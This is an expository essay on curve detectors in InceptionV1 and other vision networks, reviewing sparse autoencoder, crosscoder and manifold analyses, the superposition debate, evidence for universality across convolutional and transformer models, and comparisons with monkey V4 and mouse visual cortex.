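Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for such directions with sparse autoencoders. The method approximates a layer's activations x as

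x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where each dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ is the strength of that feature. Training rewards an accurate approximation and penalizes the total strength of the features (the L1 penalty), so that only a few are active at once. For 3b, Gorton used eight times as many features as neurons and trained only on the 5×5 branch, which contains the curve detectors.

Some of the resulting features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others filled several of the gaps, responding to drawn curves at orientations where no neuron did. A double curve neuron, 3b:359, split mainly into three features: one for each of its two curves, and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with stronger L1 penalties. As the penalty rose, the double feature became weaker and the two single-curve features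 became stronger. A stronger penalty would not generally be expected to strengthen features, so this is reasonable evidence for the split. However, it comes from one neuron and depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

Gorton called the paper a very early report and offered its results as examples, without a systematic defense. She had also assumed that each feature would stay within one branch of the layer, but in later experiments on the whole of 3b, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weights on the 5×5 branch. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the assumption affects them less than most. Still, an autoencoder for one branch can miss features that span several.

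The autoencoder results mostly support treating each of the ten original neurons as a unit. The autoencoder could have split them up, but it found features much like them. However, the results undermine the idea that a list of neurons includes all of the layer's curve detectors.

Some of the missing detectors may have another explanation. A curve with an orientation halfway between those of two ordinary detectors may excite both a little, and an autoencoder could assign that joint response its own feature. This could happen even if no unrelated features share a neuron.

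### A continuous ring

This possibility leads to a different view of the family, in which the layer represents orientation as a continuous quantity. Suppose neuron k responds to a curve at angle θ with strength r(θ − θₖ), where θₖ is its preferred angle. As the curve turns through a full circle, the neurons' responses change smoothly and return to their starting values, so together they trace a closed loop in the space of possible activations. The loop is a simple manifold, a continuous shape that can curve through a space of many dimensions.

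Gorton's next method came closer to treating the family as a whole. Gorton (2024), in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, trained a relative of the sparse autoencoder on 32 versions of each image (16 rotations and their mirror images). The model had to predict the activations for all 32 versions from those for the original alone, so each feature it learned included a record of how that feature changes under rotation. Curve features matched themselves only after 360 degrees, while a line feature did so after 180, as their geometry requires. The features also grouped into families more clearly than those of an ordinary autoencoder. Some grouping by rotation is expected because the training includes rotated images, but the training did not specify which features should repeat after 180 degrees. The published symmetry analysis compares only three features.

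Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that neurons and autoencoder features each capture only fragments of a single curve manifold. The team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and includes Cammarata. Their method replaces single directions with blocks of several directions. One block of 16 directions stayed active for curves of every orientation, while neurons and ordinary features each covered a narrow range of orientations.

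To see how the block represents orientation, they split its response into waves that repeat once, twice or three times per full turn. These accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The wave that repeats twice is the same for a curve and its reverse, and Fel and colleagues use it to explain the echoes. For instance, a neuron with the response

max(0, cos θ + 1.3 cos 2θ)

outputs 2.3 at its preferred angle, nothing at 90 degrees and 0.3 at 180. If the factor 1.3 falls to 0.5, the echo disappears. (The factors are invented.)

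The ring view makes the number of detectors less meaningful. If orientation is continuous, a larger dictionary samples it more finely than ten neurons do, but neither count measures how many curve features exist. Goodfire's *Can SAEs capture neural geometry* makes the related point that no single autoencoder feature covers a whole curved manifold, though a group of them can.

Fel and colleagues go further and call the multiplicity an artifact of the autoencoder. Their best evidence is a test on artificial data made from known manifolds, where the blocks recovered 93% to 97% of each manifold's variance and an ordinary autoencoder recovered about 53%. But that data had the structure their method assumes. In InceptionV1, a ring of ordinary bell-shaped detectors would also trace a loop, and it would produce several waves, because only a pure cosine consists of one. The block therefore describes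 the family more compactly, but it does not show that the ten neurons are the wrong units to study. The 3b neurons still have individual weights, and the circuit account explains how each gets its orientation.

### Was superposition the wrong explanation?

In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* rejected the premise behind much of this later work. Presented as a working hypothesis, the essay calls superposition "the wrong explanation for InceptionV1" and attributes the network's confusing late layers to problems with its architecture. Cammarata retrained the network with ordinary improvements to the design, at the same size and on the same data, and found 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original.

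Cammarata also withdrew the example that *Zoom In* had used to introduce superposition, in which a car detector in one layer seemed to spread its signal over dog detectors in the next, as if to store it for later. On re-examination, Cammarata found that no later neuron uses that combination. The essay proposes "recursive generalization" as an alternative to arbitrary packing: a neuron that detects one thing gradually comes to detect related things. For example, a language-model neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

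Cammarata has also reversed position on the most famous polysemantic neuron, the one for cat faces, car fronts and cat legs. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues wrote in 2020 that it was not responding to some subtle shared feature. Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). The same article reports two objections to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center thinks it gives an unrealistic picture of a field that understands less than 0.01% of the workings of leading models. Hilton's objection concerns much larger systems and has little bearing on the curve detectors in layer 3b.

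Cammarata's new position changes little for the ten curve neurons, which were never candidates for superposition, though it makes them typical rather than lucky exceptions. It is harder to apply to 3b:359, an early neuron that responds to two very different curves. Improved late layers and a reinterpreted car circuit do not explain that response. If Cammarata is right, the two curves should have something in common, perhaps an outline that contains both, as the rim of a cup accounted for 4a:406. If Gorton is right, the curves share a neuron only because the layer has too few neurons to separate them, and later neurons should combine 3b:359 with others to recover a single orientation. Cammarata's objection to the car circuit, that nothing later in the network uses the combination, is also a fair test of Gorton's features.

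## Do other vision models learn the same detectors?

The disagreement over double curve neurons and almost all the evidence on curve detectors so far concern a single network. Universality involves three claims about other networks: that they also have curve detectors, that they build them in the same way, and that most features recur like this, not just a few simple ones in the early layers. These claims need different evidence, because every vision model could have curve detectors even if each built them differently and shared none of its later features.

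### The evidence from 2020

Olah and colleagues reported finding curve detectors in every non-trivial vision model they had examined carefully. They published examples from the convolutional networks AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They had also seen a couple of low-level features recur in InceptionV3, in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch, and in networks trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes rather than objects.

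They called this evidence anecdotal. They did not say how many models they had examined, or what would have convinced them that a model had no curve detectors, so it is hard to judge how seriously they looked for a counterexample. They said a proper test would require characterizing several features in many models, then showing that the same pattern of weights connects those features in each one. The missing third article on curves might have included part of this test.

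Later work has sometimes overstated the 2020 evidence. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) credited the essay with demonstrating universality in image models and showing that the circuits are analogous. The essay offered no such evidence for circuits outside InceptionV1.

The OpenAI team found that the curve detectors in many models, including some trained on Places365, also prefer short lines perpendicular to the curve, a pattern called combing. Detecting curves doesn't require combing, so its recurrence suggests that the detectors form in partly similar ways across models, and may be better evidence of this than the curves themselves. However, wheels and clock faces appear in photographs of scenes as well as of objects, and could have produced combing in each model separately.

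### Curve detectors in a vision transformer

All four networks with published examples are convolutional, so their common design could explain why they all have curve detectors. A convolutional network slides a small window over the image, which makes it easy to combine neighboring edges into curves. A vision transformer instead cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and uses attention to pass information between patches, including distant ones.

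*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of ViT-B/16 and two other transformers, CLIP (trained on images paired with text) and DINOv2 (trained without labels). They described 200 features per layer by hand, about 6,600 in all. The curve detectors they tested from the second layer of ViT-B/16 each responded to drawn curves at a particular angle, and together they covered the full circle.

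The researchers also traced how ViT-B/16 computes one feature that responds to the upper half of a curve. Color-contrast features feed a line detector, line detectors feed a simpler curve detector, and line and curve detectors together feed the final feature. InceptionV1 builds its curve detectors in much the same order. The researchers found similar circuits in CLIP and DINOv2, where lines at different angles combine into curves. These results extend the evidence to a different architecture and different training objectives, and they partly provide the comparison of circuits that was missing in 2020.

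The circuit comparison is coarse. To keep the diagrams readable, the method averages each feature's activity over all patches and bypasses the attention mechanism. Averaging discards the kind of spatial information that gave the best evidence in InceptionV1, where the positive weights between early and later curve detectors form an arc. A feature that added up short lines at suitable angles, regardless of their position in the image, could produce a similar diagram without detecting curves. The researchers checked their method on 1,500 ImageNet images, but they tested circuits for the network's final classification, not for curve features.

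The drawn curves also tested less than the ones for InceptionV1 did. Each curve fitted inside one patch. Over a width of 16 pixels, an arc with a radius of 60 pixels departs from a straight line by only

60 − √(60² − 8²) ≈ 0.5 pixels.

The transformer's detectors therefore probably respond to much tighter curves than the ten neurons in layer 3b, and may be more like the tiny curve neurons one layer before 3a. The researchers also plotted each feature's highest activation at each angle, regardless of curvature, so a feature that responded to only one curvature could give the same plot as one that responded to many. The result supports the claim that the family covers all orientations, but it is little evidence that each feature responds to a range of curvatures.

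The study also doesn't establish how common curve detectors are. Its categories put straight and curved lines together, and the researchers found the curve detectors by inspection, without reporting what share of features they make up. The detectors are also autoencoder features, not neurons. In blind ratings, the researchers and 16 people outside the field found the transformer's neurons less interpretable than its autoencoder features in every layer. Finding curve detectors among autoencoder features is compatible with universality as Olah and colleagues defined it, since they allowed a feature to be any direction in a layer, but it doesn't support a stricter claim that other models have curve neurons like those in InceptionV1.

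### Would an untrained network pass the same tests?

If curve detectors also appeared in networks with random weights, finding them in different trained models would be little evidence of what networks learn. Researchers can check for this by using untrained networks as a null model, a comparison case that lacks the factor being studied.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Another language model wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would fire. In many settings, the predictions were about as accurate for the random networks as for the trained ones. But features in the random networks mostly fired for one or a few tokens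 (words or parts of words), even in late layers, while features in the trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers.

Something similar could happen with images. Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks may preserve structure already present in their input. They also mention that neuroscientists in the 1990s used sparse coding, the idea behind sparse autoencoders, to explain what the edge-detecting simple cells of the visual cortex respond to. Photographs contain curves at every angle, so an autoencoder might find curve features for all of them in an untrained transformer, especially in an early layer, where the activations still closely reflect the pixels. The transformer researchers compared their features with neurons and their circuits with randomly chosen ones, but they made no comparison with an untrained network.

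This doesn't mean that the transformer's curve detectors are artifacts, because Heap and colleagues studied text, and scoring how well a description predicts a feature is a looser test than a tuning curve. But without a null model, it is unclear how much of the result depends on training.

### Curvature in the monkey brain

A study comparing AlexNet with the brain included an untrained network. Area V4, in the middle of the primate visual pathway, has neurons that respond to a certain curvature at a certain position on an object's outline. *Computational modeling of the neural representation of object shape* shows a recorded V4 neuron that fires for shapes with a sharp outward bend at the top right. Some units in VisNet, a computer model of the visual pathway, learned preferences similar to those of V4 neurons.

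Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, gave AlexNet the same test that earlier researchers had given to 109 V4 neurons. The test used 51 simple shapes at up to eight rotations, 362 images in all. To each of the network's 22,096 distinct units, they fitted a model in which the response to a piece of outline with curvature c at angle a around the shape's center is proportional to

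exp(−(c − μ_c)² / 2σ_c²) × exp(−(a − μ_a)² / 2σ_a²).

Here μ_c and μ_a are the preferred curvature and angle, and σ_c and σ_a measure how far the outline can differ from those values before the response drops. The correlation r between the model's predictions and the actual responses measures how well curvature explains the unit's responses.

Many units fitted curvature about as well as V4 neurons did. The unit most similar to V4 neurons had r = 0.77, compared with 0.80 for the best V4 neuron. It also kept its preferences when the shapes moved, scoring 0.91 out of 1, compared with 0.97 for the best neuron in a separate V4 study. In the untrained network, about 14% of units still had r above 0.5, but none reached the upper range found in the trained network. A fit to curvature is therefore strong evidence that a network has learned something only when the fit is very good.

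A very good fit can be misleading. Conv2-113, a unit in AlexNet's second layer, had r = 0.78 and seemed to respond most strongly to a sharp point at the upper left. When Pospisil and colleagues looked for the photographs that activated it most, they found lines at one orientation. The shapes that activated it happened to have long edges leading up to that point. This is an actual example of the problem Olah and colleagues had raised about correlated features.

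Further tests can expose such cases. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, Conv2-113 still responded at 87% of its maximum, but its responses across the shapes had almost no correlation with its original ones. Units in the third to fifth layers more often responded to actual parts of outlines, such as the rounded lower edges of dogs' paws, and several responded to whole circles. The 2020 examples from AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50 were presented without such tests, so the objection is stronger against them than against the InceptionV1 neurons.

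The resemblance between V4 neurons and InceptionV1's curve detectors is also only partial. The V4 model depends on a curve's position relative to the center of an object, whereas the InceptionV1 experiments measured the curve's own orientation. These agree for the top of a ball but can differ for more complicated outlines. V4 neurons also respond to more than curves. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* reports that the images that most excited a group of them included textures, color combinations and eye-like shapes as well as curved contours. As evidence of combing in V4, the OpenAI team pointed to a macaque neuron for which one of the most exciting images was a circle with lines sticking outward. They considered this evidence weak, which seems right for a single neuron.

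A good match in responses can also hide differences in what cells and models prefer. *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026) reports that leading models seemed to predict the activity of monkeys' visual neurons equally well, but performed differently when researchers used them to make images meant to drive a neuron to chosen firing rates.

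### A prediction about the brain

Biologists already knew of curve detectors in animals, so finding them in networks gave no new prediction about the brain. Olah and colleagues thought that successfully predicting a feature of the brain from networks would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors to them as a candidate. These neurons, found in InceptionV1 and other networks, respond to fine detail on one side of their window and coarse patterns on the other. They seem to help find the edges of objects, particularly against a blurred background.

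The closest thing to a test came six years later, in mice. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, recorded neurons while mice viewed 5,100 photographs, then trained a convolutional network to predict each neuron's responses. They used the network to make 20 images for each neuron that differed as much as possible but were all predicted to excite it strongly. When the same mice viewed these images, the neurons responded about 75% as strongly as they did to their single best image, compared with a predicted 85%.

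For many neurons, the images had one part that always contained the same pattern and another that could contain any piece of a certain texture. Among 1,200 randomly chosen neurons, 76.5% preferred finer detail in the texture part. The team then showed the predictive network artificial images with object-shaped boundaries between striped regions. For 39.2% of the neurons, the best boundary separated stripes that differed only in fineness, and for another 38.3% the stripes differed in both fineness and direction. Ding and colleagues wrote that the property "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors.

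This supports the suggestion in *Zoom In*, but less directly than a planned test would. The team set out to study which changes to an image leave a neuron's response intact, and drew the parallel afterward. They tested the artificial boundaries only on the predictive network, not on the mice. The finding also describes a broad tendency, since 99.1% of the neurons preferred some kind of boundary to uniform stripes, whereas high-low frequency detectors are a particular family within a layer. Both systems seem likely to share a strategy for finding boundaries, but it is a stronger claim that they contain the same detector.

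### Shared data and early layers

Mice, monkeys and image classifiers may have similar detectors because they all see similar things. Even Places365, which replaces objects with scenes, consists of photographs. This is partly how universality is supposed to work, since similar features should form when systems learn similar tasks from similar data. Similar images are also not enough without learning, since the untrained AlexNet does not produce the best curvature fits. But the similarity of the images still limits the claim, because nothing so far indicates that a network trained on very different images, such as pictures made entirely of straight lines, would learn to detect curves.

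It is also possible that early features recur across models and most later ones do not. Both features that Olah and colleagues compared across models come from early layers, and they said they did not know whether the pattern would hold more widely. Edges and curves are useful for almost any visual task, while later features depend more on the categories a network has to distinguish. ImageNet contains about a hundred kinds of dogs. Of the ten AlexNet output units that best fitted the curvature model, five were for animals such as foxes and wolves, whose pointed ears suited the test shapes. Features for detecting these animals would be less useful in a network trained to recognize kitchens and beaches. Cammarata's retrained version of InceptionV1 suggests that late neurons can also change with the network's design, even when the training data is the same.

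The transformer study covers later layers, and the features it describes progress from colors and lines to objects, as they do in convolutional networks. But two networks can both have "object" features without having the same object features. The claim that most features recur across models has little direct support so far.

### Weak and strong universality

Networks could also follow the same principles but each implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways, which Chughtai and colleagues call weak universality. Under strong universality, models trained in similar ways would all learn the same features and circuits.

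Their evidence comes from small networks trained on group operations, mathematical rules for combining two elements into a third. A simple example is addition on a clock with 113 hours. A network can represent the number a as a rotation by the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number that sets how fast the rotation turns. Adding a and b then means performing one rotation after the other, and the network can score each possible answer c by

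2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is the correct sum. Any k from 1 to 112 works, so two networks can use the same method with different values of k.

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks of two architectures on seven groups and found the same general method in all of them. For one group, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, they trained 50 networks that differed only in their random starting weights. These networks learned different representations (the counterparts of k) and different numbers of them. The choice was not completely random, since some representations were common and one never appeared, but studying a single network would not have shown which ones the others used.

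For curves, weak universality would mean that vision models tend to build families of rotated detectors from lines and smaller curves, but differ in the number of detectors, their preferred angles, and whether each is a single neuron. The evidence from the transformers fits this better than it fits strong universality. The analogy with the networks that Chughtai and colleagues studied is limited, because those networks learned group operations, which can have many equally valid solutions, and no one knows how many good ways there are to detect a curve. If there are only a few, vision models could resemble one another more closely than those networks do.
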